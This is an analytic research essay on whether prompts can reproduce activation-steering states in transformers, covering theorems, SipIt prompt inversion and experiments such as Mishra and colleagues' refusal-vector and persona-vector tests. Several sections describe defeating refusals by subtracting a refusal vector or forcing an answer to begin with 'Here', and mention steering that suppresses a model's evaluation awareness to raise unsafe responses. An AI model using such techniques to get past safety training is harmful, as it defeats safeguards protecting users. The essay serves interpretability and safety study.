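Meyer and colleagues apply a counting argument to transformers of any depth with any given weights. An operator has *k* texts of *m* tokens each and wants a particular output vector for every token. The soft prompt has $m_p$ vectors, no vector is longer than *r*, and *L* is now the most the model can magnify a change in its input. If outputs have to be accurate to within $\varepsilon$, the share of possible answer lists that some prompt can produce is at most

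$$\left[\frac{(3Lr/\varepsilon)^{m_p}}{(r/3\varepsilon)^{mk}}\right]^d.$$

The numerator limits how many prompts have noticeably different effects, and the denominator counts noticeably different lists of answers.

With *r* = 1, $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, *L* = 100 and one-token texts, a prompt of ten vectors cannot reach every list of 30 answers. For 40 answers, the reachable share is below $10^{-16}$, even if each vector has only one coordinate. Real models may have a far larger *L*, but the limit on *k* depends only on the logarithm of *L*, so even *L* = $10^{50}$ would give a limit of about 34 answers per prompt vector. As with the earlier count of text continuations, most of these lists are arbitrary, and answers that follow a pattern may need a much shorter prompt.

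Meyer and colleagues also prove a limit that holds for prompts of any length. They treat a long prompt as a distribution of vectors, because attention depends on the proportions in which different vectors occur. At a fixed accuracy, only finitely many distributions have noticeably different effects. In the example above, with 768 dimensions, the limit only takes effect at more than $10^{1768}$ answers. It therefore cannot explain failures at the lengths people use, although Meyer and colleagues present it as a formal explanation of why models perform worse on long contexts.

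Some universality proofs also require impossibly long prompts. Meyer and colleagues examine a transformer that Hu and colleagues built to memorise datasets through its prompt. If it had the same dimension as BERT-base, a small older model, it would need a prompt length of more than $10^{10^{640}}$ to memorise two pairs of two-token texts, even with an allowed error about as large as the longest embeddings in BERT-base.

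### Why the theorems are compatible

A prefix cannot change how a head divides attention among the text's own tokens. Petrov and colleagues' construction works despite this limit because each text token gets its answer by attending to the prefix. The construction is also consistent with the "boss" and "friend" example. A one-layer lookup can distinguish texts only through the query, and the two queries in that example are the same. The deeper construction merges the whole text first, so its later queries differ.

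| Result | Frozen weights | Prefix or soft prompt | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every Lipschitz function, from a stored list | Designed for one accuracy | Fixed length | Look up the function's number |
| Every continuous function on a sphere, with one head | Designed once | Longer for greater accuracy | Store the target's values |
| A broad class of functions, with one random layer | Random | Depends on vector length and dimension | Solve linear equations |
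| Some pairs of examples are impossible, in one layer | Given | Any length | None exists |
| Most long lists of answers are impossible | Given, any depth | Vectors of limited size | None exists for most lists |
| Attention ratios within the text stay fixed, in one layer | Given | Any length | Holds for every prefix |

The experiments also raise the question of whether training can find a suitable prefix. A lookup requires the prefix vectors' shares of attention to change sharply between inputs. In GPT-2's first layer, the shares within a trained prefix hardly changed between texts, so that prefix was not performing a lookup there. *Towards Infinite-Long Prefix in Transformer* (2024) proves that training converges for extremely long prefixes, but in a simplified attention model that reads one token. The proof doesn't show whether training could have found a prefix for the double histogram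 task in a complete transformer.

### Hard prompts and trained models

Hard prompts are a special case of soft prompts, so the same limits apply to them. The universality theorems do not carry over in the same way, because real tokens may not provide the vectors a lookup needs. Petrov suggests, but doesn't test, encoding each soft vector as a sequence of real tokens. By the earlier count for Falcon's vocabulary, a vector of 2,048 coordinates would take 2,048 tokens, and the frozen model would have to turn them back into the vector. Qiu and colleagues' programmable transformer works with hard prompts, but its weights are also designed for the purpose.

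None of the universality theorems covers a model trained on text. Petrov thinks such training is very unlikely to produce his weights, although he suggests that developers could include a lookup head in every layer to guarantee that prefixes can control how the model processes individual tokens. Random weights can't stand in for trained ones, because training may create or remove the directions that a prompt needs. It is still unknown which functions a given trained transformer can approximate with a prefix, and Petrov expects this question to be considerably harder than proving that a suitable transformer exists.

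## How close prompts come to steered states

The lack of an exact match would hardly matter in practice if some prompt came as close to the steered state as two rewordings of the same request come to each other. Mishra and colleagues searched for matching prompts in five ways and found none, but several of these searches were unlikely to find a near match even if one existed.

The researchers tested two steering vectors on each of three small chat models: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. The refusal vector is the average state on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, and subtracting it makes a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The persona vector, made with a method from Chen and colleagues, gives the model an evil character. When asked how to get ahead at work, the steered Llama model recommended sabotage. The researchers tried ten prompts with each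 vector. They used a strength of −1 for refusal. For the persona, they used 2 on Qwen and 1 on Llama and Gemma, which wrote garbage at 2.

### Recovering a prompt from its states

SipIt, the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues based on their injectivity proof, recovers a prompt from its hidden states in one layer. It needs the state at every position, so for the prompt "Meeting moved to Thursday", with one token per word, it needs four states.

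1. SipIt runs the model on single tokens until one of them gives the observed first state. That token is "Meeting".
2. It keeps "Meeting" and tries tokens after it until the second state matches, which gives "moved".
3. It continues in this way to the end of the prompt.

This works because a state depends only on its own token and earlier ones. The number of trials needed to recover a prompt is at most its length in tokens times the vocabulary size, and SipIt uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens, including some strings of random tokens, in an average of 28 seconds. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. SipIt also recovered 50 ten-token prompts from 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B without error, after trying about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary.

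Mishra and colleagues first confirmed that SipIt could recover their prompts from natural states. On steered states, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. They then had it accept the nearest token at each position. This usually returned the original prompt; otherwise, only a few tokens differed, such as the marker that ends the user's turn. Stronger steering did not bring the states closer to other tokens. The reconstructed prompts always led to unsteered answers, as expected from prompts nearly identical to the originals. A 4-bit version of the Llama model behaved similarly.

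### Why SipIt was almost certain to fail

At the first position, SipIt can compare the steered state only with the states that single tokens produce. Llama has about 128,000 of these states in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and almost no steering vector would turn one of them into another. In a chat model, the template usually fixes the first token, so a user can produce only one state there.

SipIt also assumes that the matching prompt has as many tokens as the original. This excludes the most obvious way to imitate steering, which is to put an instruction before the request. The instruction would change the states of all the later tokens without changing the tokens themselves.

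Mishra and colleagues accepted a token as a match if its state was about ten times closer to the target state than the next-best token's, to allow for numerical differences from running prompts in batches. A very weakly steered state would pass this test, and SipIt would return the original prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues prove something similar for their own version, which tolerates errors smaller than half the smallest gap between the states of candidate tokens. A failure therefore shows that the steering vector is not tiny compared with these gaps, but it doesn't measure how close a longer prompt could come.

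Mishra and colleagues suggest that steered states return to the original prompt, even at high strengths, because steering causes unnatural shifts that another prompt cannot imitate. But the geometry of the space would produce the same result for most vectors. With the text fixed, steering moves the state at the steered layer by exactly $c = |\lambda|\lVert v\rVert$, so the original token is always at distance *c*. Suppose the state of another token lies a distance *g* from the original, at an angle $\varphi$ from the direction of the push. It becomes the nearest token only if

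$$g < 2c\cos\varphi.$$

If *g* is 10, *c* is 20 and $\cos\varphi$ is 0.1, the right-hand side is 4. The steered state is 20 away from the original token and 21.4 away from the other, even though the push was twice as long as the gap between them. In 2,048 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and the largest cosine among 128,000 unrelated directions would be about 0.1. At that cosine, the push would have to be roughly five times the gap before any other token became the nearest. Swapping one token for another therefore rarely moves a state along the steering vector, but a change of context still might.

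### Adding worked examples

Mishra and colleagues next tested longer prompts. They placed between 1 and 64 worked examples before a harmful test request. Each example paired another harmful request with the steered model's answer to it. They added the steered model's answer after the test request, then compared the states across the test request and its answer with the steered states for the same words without the examples.

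In the Llama model, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as the number of examples increased. Yet with 32 or 64 examples the model refused much less often, so its behaviour became more like the steered model's while its states moved further away. Mishra and colleagues conclude that examples and steering produce a similar result in different ways. In Qwen, Gemma and the 4-bit Llama model, the distance did not shrink either, but it stayed almost constant.

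A growing distance does not mean that the examples failed to move the states in the direction of steering. Suppose they move a state by *a* in that direction and by *b* at right angles to it. The distance to the steered state is then

$$\sqrt{(c-a)^2 + b^2}.$$

The following numbers are invented, with a steering push of length 10.

| Prompt | Movement along the steering direction | Movement across it | Distance to the steered state |
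|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Request with a short instruction | 6 | 5 | 6.4 |
| Request with 64 examples | 9 | 15 | 15.0 |

The 64 examples produce nine tenths of the steering shift, more than the short instruction does, yet they end up furthest from the steered state. This is because their topics, wording, length and other features also move the activations perpendicular to the steering direction. The experiment did not include a control prefix of harmless examples of the same length, which would have shown how much of the distance comes from extra text alone.

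The behaviour is also less similar than the success rates suggest. Mishra and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of common refusals. In the sample they print, the model still refused a request for a hacking program after 16 examples. After 64, it offered a social media program to promote a secure network, which neither refuses nor answers the request. If a prompt does not produce the steered behaviour, we have little reason to expect it to produce similar states.

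### Rewriting, copying and soft prefixes

Mishra and colleagues also ran three smaller experiments, which they call preliminary.

Researchers used GEPA, a method that improves a prompt by repeatedly rewriting it, to look for prompts that would make a model give the steered answer. GEPA usually produced a prompt that quoted part of that answer and told the model to continue it. In their example, Llama-3.1-8B still refused. The activation states did not match the steered ones either, but GEPA had optimised only the text of the answer.

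Next, they put the whole steered answer into the prompt and told Llama-3.2-1B to copy it. The model did so word for word, but its states at those positions still differed from the steered ones. This is the paper's clearest case of the same text coming from different states. However, the prompt is unusual because it makes the model keep track of its place in the passage it is copying, which the steered model doesn't have to do. Such a prompt could match the output without coming close to the steered states, so this result is weak evidence of what a prompt chosen for its effect on the states could do.

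Finally, they trained separate soft prefixes of 1 to 15 vectors for each request. None reproduced the steered answer. In the sample they print, the best prefix had four vectors and made the model write a fragment of network code. Replacing these vectors with the nearest real tokens made the model refuse again. This experiment also tests text, and the non-existence theorems do not apply to soft prefixes.

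The failure here probably has more to do with training than with what soft prefixes can reach. In Llama-3.2-1B, a soft prefix of 15 vectors has 30,720 adjustable numbers, and every 15-token hard prompt corresponds to one setting of them. Cherepanova and Zou's searches found 20-token hard prompts for most short target texts but often failed on longer ones, and the steered answers here were long.

### How far prompts move along a steering direction

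To compare a prompt with a steering vector, we can express the prompt's effect as an equivalent steering strength. If changing the prompt from *s* to *s′* changes the state from $h(s)$ to $h(s')$, the equivalent strength is

$$\lambda_{\text{eq}} = \frac{v\cdot\big(h(s') - h(s)\big)}{\lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

A value of 1 means the prompt moved the state as far along *v* as steering at strength 1 would. The formula does not measure movement perpendicular to *v*.

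For a difference-of-means vector *v*, replacing a prompt from $D_-$ with one from $D_+$ has, by definition, an average equivalent strength of exactly 1 at the layer and positions used to compute *v*. Subtracting the refusal vector at strength 1 therefore moves the average state for harmful requests to the average state for harmless ones. At those positions, this steering keeps the average state within the range of ordinary prompts, at least along *v*. But Mishra and colleagues add the vector at every position, and the natural difference between the two groups may be much smaller at other positions.

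Persona vectors require more care, because steering starts from a neutral request. *Steer Like the LLM* uses data generated by Chen and colleagues' method, with five instructions that bring out a trait and five that bring out its opposite. Suppose a vector comes from these two kinds of prompt, and we measure positions along it on a scale where the average opposite prompt is at 0 and the average trait prompt is at 1. If a neutral request is at 0.3, steering at strength 1 takes it to 1.3, and at strength 2 to 2.3. The strength of 2 that Mishra and colleagues used for Qwen would therefore go well past the average trait prompt, wherever the neutral request lies between the two groups. Some individual prompts will lie beyond 1, but we can't tell from the average how far. If the vector is computed by averaging over the model's responses, part of the difference between the groups comes from the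 words in those responses and not directly from the instructions.

*Steer Like the LLM* removes this last problem by holding the response fixed. It runs a model on the same response twice, once with an instruction that brings out a trait and once without, and subtracts the states at each token. The difference, $\delta$, is the instruction's effect. The paper then steers the model without the instruction and calculates a relative error,

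$$\frac{\lVert \delta - \delta_{\text{steer}}\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert},$$

where $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ is the effect of steering. A model without steering scores 1. In Llama-3.2-3B, with sycophancy as the trait, methods that steered a single layer scored above 1 at that layer. The steered states were therefore further from the prompted states than the unsteered ones were.

This also tells us something about the distance that the instruction moved the state. For a push of length *c* along *v*,

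$$\lVert\delta - \delta_{\text{steer}}\rVert^2 = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 - 2ca + c^2,$$

where *a* is again the prompt's movement along the steering direction. The relative error is above 1 exactly when *c* is greater than 2*a*, which means that the instruction moved the state less than half as far along *v* as steering did. A prompt that covers 40 per cent of the steering distance would produce such an error even if it moved the state in no other direction.

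The figure is an average over tokens, however, and *Steer Like the LLM* finds that a prompt's effect varies widely from token to token. The effect is strong at sentence markers and at points where the answer could either show the trait or not, and almost zero at many other tokens. Where $\delta$ is close to zero, a constant push gives a very large relative error, and a few such tokens can raise the average above 1. The instruction may have matched or exceeded the push at the tokens where it acted most strongly.

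Zhu and Zhu provide some independent evidence that prompts and steering vectors act in related directions. They construct vectors to imitate an added prompt token and report that these correlate highly with difference-of-means vectors. But the constructed vectors match a prompt's effect on attention and do not measure the shift the prompt itself causes in an activation state.

### Searching for prompts that excite a direction

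Ordinary instructions may not be the most effective prompts. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) search for text that activates a chosen part of a model as strongly as possible. They adapt greedy coordinate gradient, the search method behind many gibberish prompts, to look for both high activation and fluent wording. This produces a set of prompts ranging from the most fluent to the most activating. The target can be a single neuron, an output score or any direction in the activation space, so it could be a steering vector.

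*ContextBench* (2025) is a benchmark for a similar task, editing a passage so that it activates a chosen latent but stays fluent. A latent is a direction that researchers extract from a model's states, ideally one for each concept. *ADAPT* (2026) scores such prompts by an activation ratio. Three raters examined prompts for 60 latents, including ten added because their prompts had ratios above 1.0. Those high-activation prompts were overwhelmingly interpretable, so strong activation does not always require meaningless text.

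These activation scores do not translate directly into steering strengths. Thompson and colleagues compare their prompts with the dataset texts that activate a feature most, so a higher score shows that a prompt activates the feature more strongly than natural examples do, but not whether it reaches strength 1 or 5 on a particular steering vector. To determine that, we would also need the vector's length and the unsteered model's projection onto it, both measured at the same layer and position.

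A search of this kind also doesn't limit movement perpendicular to the target direction. For example, the prompt that pushes a state furthest towards formality might also add information about royal weddings. To imitate a steered state, the search would have to reward movement along the target direction and penalise movement perpendicular to it.

### A steered state can be near a prompted one

Some steered states lie close to states that prompts produce. *Steer Like the LLM* trains interventions at every layer to reproduce the effect of a prompt, with one direction per layer and a strength that depends on the token. It also measures how much the states vary across instructions that request the same trait. In Llama-3.2-3B, from layer 10 onwards, the steered states were significantly closer to the prompted states than the states from equivalent instructions were to each other. Other models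 and traits showed similar trends.

Judged by how much rewordings of an instruction differ from each other, these steered states have near matches among prompts, although almost surely no exact ones. The comparison somewhat favours the intervention, which was trained on five instructions and can approximate their average effect. If the effects vary at random around that average, two instructions will differ from each other by about 1.4 times as much as either differs from the average. The method also starts from a prompt and trains the steering to imitate it, whereas Mishra and colleagues start from an existing vector and look for a prompt. Finding a steering vector close to a given prompt does not show that every steering vector has a prompt close to it.

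In *Steer Like the LLM*, training steering to imitate prompting barely reduced the distance between steered and prompted states for several formatting instructions. A single direction per layer seems too simple to capture their effects.

Distance at the steered layer can also be a poor guide to distance in later layers. The single-layer methods that scored above 1 at the steered layer dropped below 1 in later layers, so the steered states ended up closer to the prompted ones than the unsteered states were. The model's later computation had partly turned a uniform shift into the uneven pattern that a prompt produces. Mishra and colleagues measured distance only at the steered layer, so their experiments would miss this effect.

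Zhu and Zhu's exact match between steering and an added prompt token also shows how a large difference can have little effect on an attention head. With the other states fixed and keys of 128 coordinates, the match holds for any change to the query within a subspace of 126 or 127 dimensions, however large. Even a small change along the remaining one or two dimensions can break it. Zhu and Zhu confirmed in OLMo 3 7B that the error was very small when the query stayed in the subspace and grew as it moved away.

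### What a better test would measure

A better test would replace the single distance with three measurements. Let *x* be the steered state and *h′* the state that a candidate prompt produces at the same token. With $\hat v$ for the direction of the steering push, scaled to length 1, the gaps along and across that direction are

$$e_{\parallel} = \hat v\cdot(x - h'), \qquad e_{\perp} = \big\lVert (x-h') - e_{\parallel}\hat v\big\rVert.$$

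Dividing $e_{\parallel}$ by *c* gives the share of the steering push that the prompt does not reproduce. In the invented example above, the 64 examples would have a gap of 1 along the vector, or 10 per cent of the push, and a gap of 15 perpendicular to it.

The third measurement is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the steered and prompted models, taken at every token of the same response. It shows whether the remaining gaps matter to the output. For a small difference *e* in one state, with the rest of the computation fixed, it is approximately

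$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^\top J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J\,e,$$

where *p* holds the next-token probabilities and *J* describes how the output scores respond to small changes in the state. Suppose the matrix between $e^\top$ and *e* has the entry 0.04 for one direction and 0.000001 for another. A shift of 1 in the first direction gives a divergence of 0.02, while a shift of 100 in the second gives only 0.005. Steering pushes are often too large for this approximation, but running the model with each gap removed in turn would measure the effect directly.

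The search for candidate prompts should allow any prompt length and try to match the steered state itself, not only the steered text. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) moves a state's projection onto the steering direction to a chosen value, instead of adding the same vector everywhere, and a prompt search could aim for that same value. A successful prompt should also work on requests that the search did not use, because steering applies one vector to all requests.

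The results would need two baselines. Rewordings of the same instruction show how much states and probabilities vary when the meaning stays the same. Neutral prefixes of the same length as the candidate show how much of the gap across the vector comes from adding text alone.

If a prompt stayed within the range of the rewordings on all three measurements, the lack of an exact preimage would make no practical difference for that vector and strength. If it closed the gap along the vector but the probabilities still differed widely, the movement across the vector would matter. A search that failed to close the gap along the vector would be harder to interpret, since a better search might succeed. Repeating the test at strengths from 0.25 to 4 would help, because prompts that come close to the steered state, if any exist, should be easiest to find at the lowest strength.

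## Whether steering owes its successes to unreachable states

Mishra and colleagues conclude that steering "can succeed by pushing models into internal states" that no prompt reaches. They compare steering to a brain implant that moves a muscle by outside stimulation instead of through natural motor control. Their theorems do not establish this causal claim, because almost every steered state is unreachable whether or not the steering works.

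The hypothesis can explain success only if it concerns distance. For a given behaviour, let $S(\lambda)$ be the score that steering achieves at strength $\lambda$, let $P$ be the score of the best prompt, and let $R$ be the region of states within some tolerance of those that prompts produce. The hypothesis then makes two claims:

1. Steering beats prompting, so $S(\lambda) > P$ at some strength.
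2. The advantage depends on leaving $R$, so it would disappear if the operator kept the steered states inside.

Steering could beat a prompt for reasons that don't require a state outside $R$. An operator can tune the strength of a steering vector more finely than an instruction, and GenCtrl found instructions imprecise in its experiments. Steering also adds the vector at every position, so a long text doesn't dilute it. And there may be an equally effective prompt that nobody has found.

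### Behaviours that resist a prompt

The clearest candidate for such an advantage comes from a test of refusals. Mishra and colleagues gave seven models 572 harmful requests and counted the answers that contained no stock refusal phrase. They then tried forcing the answer to begin with the word "Here" and, separately, subtracting the refusal vector. The table gives the share of answers without a refusal phrase for four of the models.

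| Model | No intervention | Answer begins with "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16% | 96% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48% | 77% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4% | 93% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B after latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91% |

In most of the models, forcing one word had nearly as much effect as steering. Latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave well while an attacker disturbs its hidden states, made the model resistant to the forced word but not to the steering vector.

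This fits the claim that steering can beat prompting, but one word is a poor substitute for the best prompt. Mishra and colleagues also cite a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests. Steering that suppressed its awareness of being evaluated raised the rate, to 8 per cent in one trial, but standard tests don't search for the prompt most likely to produce unsafe responses.

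Even if no prompt could break the retrained model's refusals, the steered states might still be made up of ordinary values. Suppose one coordinate of a state represents whether the request is harmful and another whether the model is about to refuse. Harmless requests produce (0, 0) and harmful ones produce (1, 1). Subtracting the refusal vector turns (1, 1) into (1, 0). Prompts often produce a 1 in the first coordinate or a 0 in the second, but safety training has made the combination rare or impossible. Steering would then succeed by creating an unusual combination without pushing either coordinate to an extreme. This is a narrower version of the hypothesis, and testing it would require measuring how far such states are from natural ones.

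### AxBench and its successor

For many behaviours, steering works no better than prompting, so there is no advantage to explain. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well different methods make a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. They used 500 concepts and two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For prompting, they had another language model write an instruction for each concept and placed it before the user's request. They trained the steering methods that need labelled data on 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

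A language model judged each answer on three scales from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept (*c*), relevance to the request (*r*) and fluency (*f*). The overall score is their harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f},$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer full of the concept but only partly relevant and fluent scores 3/(0.5 + 1 + 1), or 1.2. An answer that is all bridge and no grammar scores 0.

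| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Average over four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to break hidden states into many directions, each of which can serve as a steering vector. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one vector per concept to both detect the concept and produce it. It performed nearly as well as prompting on the smaller model but far worse than prompting on the larger one, where prompting improved by about half.

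In AxBench, the steering methods did worse than prompting despite more tuning. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on half of the test requests and used the best one on the other half, while prompting had a single attempt. But every concept in the benchmark came with a description in words, so every target could be named in a prompt. AxBench therefore shows that prompting is better than steering at inducing concepts that people can describe. It doesn't test behaviours that a model has learned to withhold, where the hypothesis is more plausible.

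Wu and colleagues blamed the weak results of sparse autoencoders partly on poor concept labels. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, using AxBench ratings for Gemma-2-9B on several Stack Exchange forums. This may change the ranking of steering methods, but it would support the hypothesis only if the better vectors also beat a good prompt.

### What happens at high strengths

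Stronger steering can work worse, which suggests that leaving the natural region is not useful in itself. In AxBench, raising the strength lowered the relevance score for every method. In the earlier layers, the concept score rose and then fell, so very strong steering was worse than moderate steering even at producing the concept. When Mishra and colleagues raised the strength of the persona vector from 1 to 2, two of the three models they tested wrote garbage.

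Normalisation can explain part of this, because it makes the output depend less on the text as the steering vector gets larger. The states least likely to be useful are therefore those with a larger norm than any prompt can produce, which are also the states most certain to be unreachable by prompting.

The hypothesis could still hold for states just outside the region prompts can reach. Scores that rise and then fall as steering strength increases are consistent with this, but they would look the same if steering worked best just inside the region, and neither experiment located the boundary.

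### Vectors made from prompts

According to a rival account, steering works by reproducing the effects of prompts. A difference-of-means vector comes from prompted states, so adding it while the model processes a new text has the effect of a formal prompt, and a higher strength increases that effect.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* provides the best evidence for this account. It varies the text and token positions that supply the vector while keeping the intervention the same. It steers three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to mention a given thing (such as coffee), adopt a style, refuse, or produce readable nonsense. An answer counts as a success only if it shows the behaviour and remains readable.

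| Text that supplied the vector | State at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that requests the behaviour | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| The same prompt with an answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer alone | 21.6% | 19.8% |

If the behaviour is writing with emojis, the best time to read the state for a steering vector is after the prompt has asked for emojis but before any has appeared. Answers full of emojis produce much weaker vectors. Combining an instruction with three worked examples, and reading the state just before the behaviour would begin, produced even stronger vectors in all three models.

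The same pattern appeared on tasks with a single correct answer, such as giving the antonym of "big". Vectors from states before the answer steered well, and much more reliably than vectors from texts that already contained "small". Removing the part of the answer-based vectors that points in the same direction as the pre-answer states lowered their success rate in Gemma-2-9B from 52 to 31 per cent. Much of these vectors' effect had therefore come from the model preparing to produce the behaviour rather than from the finished text.

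These results also suggest that AxBench underestimates difference-of-means steering. Wu and colleagues averaged states over texts in which the answer contained the concept but the request did not mention it, which is close to the weakest recipe in the table.

The most effective vectors came from what the paper calls tail subtraction. It takes the state after the instruction, the examples and a final question with an unfinished answer, and subtracts the state after the question and unfinished answer alone:

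$$v = \text{average of}\;\big[h(\text{instruction, examples, question}) - h(\text{question})\big].$$

Replacing an ordinary contrast between positive and negative prompts with this vector raised success from 60 to 86 per cent in Gemma, from 35 to 55 per cent in Llama and from 58 to 73 per cent in Qwen. The vector, the best in the study, is the average effect of adding a prompt, measured just before the behaviour begins.

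But a vector made from reachable states can produce unreachable ones, as the earlier example of an attention head showed. *Where Steering Signals Come From* tries several strengths and reports the best score, so some of the best-scoring vectors may have moved activations further than the prompts used to make them did. This search also inflates the absolute scores compared with using a single preset strength, although the main ranking held when the researchers chose the settings on separate questions.

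### Steering and examples on one scale

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe steering and prompting with a single formula. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would make various statements, and measured how often its yes-or-no answers matched a persona, such as a narcissist. They placed up to 128 answers that fit the persona before the question, and also added a difference-of-means vector to the model's activations at 33 strengths.

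In Bayesian terms, the model starts with a prior probability that the persona applies, and each example adds evidence. Bigelow and colleagues propose that steering changes the prior. If *p* is the probability of an answer that matches the persona and *N* the number of examples, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\lambda + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here *b* is the prior without steering, *a* measures how sensitive the model is to the vector, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ describe how quickly evidence accumulates. Because $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, each new example counts for less than the one before.

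The table uses invented values, with *a* = 3, *b* = −6, $\gamma$ = 1.5 and $\alpha$ = 0.5.

| Steering strength | No examples | 4 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |

One unit of steering has the same effect as the first four examples or the next twelve. Near the middle of the scale, a small change in steering or in the number of examples has a large effect on behaviour.

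After the researchers fitted the four numbers for each persona, the formula's predictions for strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the persona more likely than not. The results were similar for Qwen and Gemma models and for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but steering had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini.

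Where the formula holds, enough examples can match any answer probability that steering produces. The experiment cannot show whether steering ever does better, because the researchers chose tasks on which they expected up to 128 examples to bring the model close to 100 per cent. This leaves a steering vector almost no room to beat the best prompt.

The formula also doesn't show what happens inside the model. A constant shift in the log-odds could come from an ordinary instruction or from a state that no text produces. Mishra and colleagues call the Bayesian view a useful abstraction, but argue that there may be no set of examples that reproduces the internal path steering creates. They are right about exact states, but this doesn't show that the difference in states causes any difference in behaviour.

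The formula fails at high steering strengths. It held between −3 and 3 for narcissism and two other harmful personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for two nihilistic personas. Beyond those ranges, the probability of an answer matching the persona fell back to 50 per cent, even after many examples. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that steering this strong pushes states outside the region where the model represents these concepts. We would expect 50 per cent if the model's answers no longer depended on the question, because the persona's answer is "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the rest.

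The formula nevertheless works over a fairly wide range. A strength of 3 moves the state three times the distance between the average states of the two contrast sets, so steering may keep working predictably some way beyond the states that its own contrast prompts produce. The experiment does not show whether other prompts reach that far.

The researchers also found that, after they scaled all the vectors to the same length, those taken from contexts with several examples had a weaker effect than those taken from a single question. This is hard to explain if steering simply replays the effect of a prompt, as the rival account holds, because vectors from several examples might then be expected to work especially well. The researchers call the result counter-intuitive and leave it unexplained.

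### Different vectors with similar effects

Some of the distance that steering covers may have nothing to do with its success. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors produce the same behaviour. For small pushes, steering changes the model's output scores by about $\lambda Jv$, where *J* again describes how the scores respond to the hidden state. If $Jv_0 = 0$, adding $v_0$ to the steering vector makes no difference:

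$$J(v + v_0) = Jv.$$

However, *J* changes from prompt to prompt, so a $v_0$ with no effect on one prompt may affect another. By their definition, vectors are equivalent only if they produce the same outputs for every prompt, and the proof doesn't show that any $v_0$ meets this condition. The claim is easier to defend as an approximation, and their experiments test it in that form.

They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, including formality. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 changed the average trait score by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Effects below 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible. They also compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the states vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions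 (cosine −0.54), but their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

Such small differences do not prove the vectors are interchangeable. The differences are also small if neither vector has much effect, or if the original vector is so much longer than 1 that adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 hardly changes its direction.

Still, two different vectors can be equally effective. If, for example, a behaviour depends only on the first of two coordinates, the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same effect on it, although their cosine is −0.6. If the state starts at (0, 0) and prompts can move its second coordinate only between −1 and 1, adding either vector takes the state outside the natural region. But (1, 0) has the same effect and may keep the state inside. Anyone who tested only the first two vectors might wrongly conclude that the behaviour requires an unnatural state,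 because both vectors also change the second coordinate.

### An experiment that could decide the question

To separate the two accounts, researchers could increase the steering strength gradually and record where it starts to beat the best prompt.

1. Choose some behaviours that prompts change only partly, so that steering has room to do better. Refusals after latent adversarial training are one candidate. Concepts from AxBench would serve as a comparison.
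2. Search for the best prompt among instructions, worked examples and optimized strings. Give this search as much tuning as the steering vector receives, and test both on new requests.
3. Record the hidden states that these prompts, ordinary text and prompts optimized to excite the vector produce. These states give an estimate of $R$, including how far it extends along the steering vector.
4. Remove any parts of the vector that do not affect the behaviour. Then raise the strength from zero to well beyond the edge of $R$ and score each result for behaviour, relevance and fluency.

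Suppose the best prompt succeeds on 60 per cent of requests and the region ends at a steering strength of 1.5. The two accounts might then predict the following success rates for steering (all numbers are invented).

| Strength | Position of the steered state | If success depends on leaving the region | If steering delivers the same effect more efficiently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Inside | 30% | 45% |
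| 1.0 | Inside | 50% | 75% |
| 1.5 | At the edge | 58% | 80% |
| 2.0 | Outside | 80% | 78% |
| 4.0 | Far outside | 10% | 10% |

In both columns, steering eventually beats the prompt and then breaks down at high strength, so comparing best scores cannot distinguish the two accounts. They differ on whether steering overtakes the prompt before or after it crosses the edge. If steering never overtakes the prompt, as with most methods in AxBench, there is no advantage to explain.

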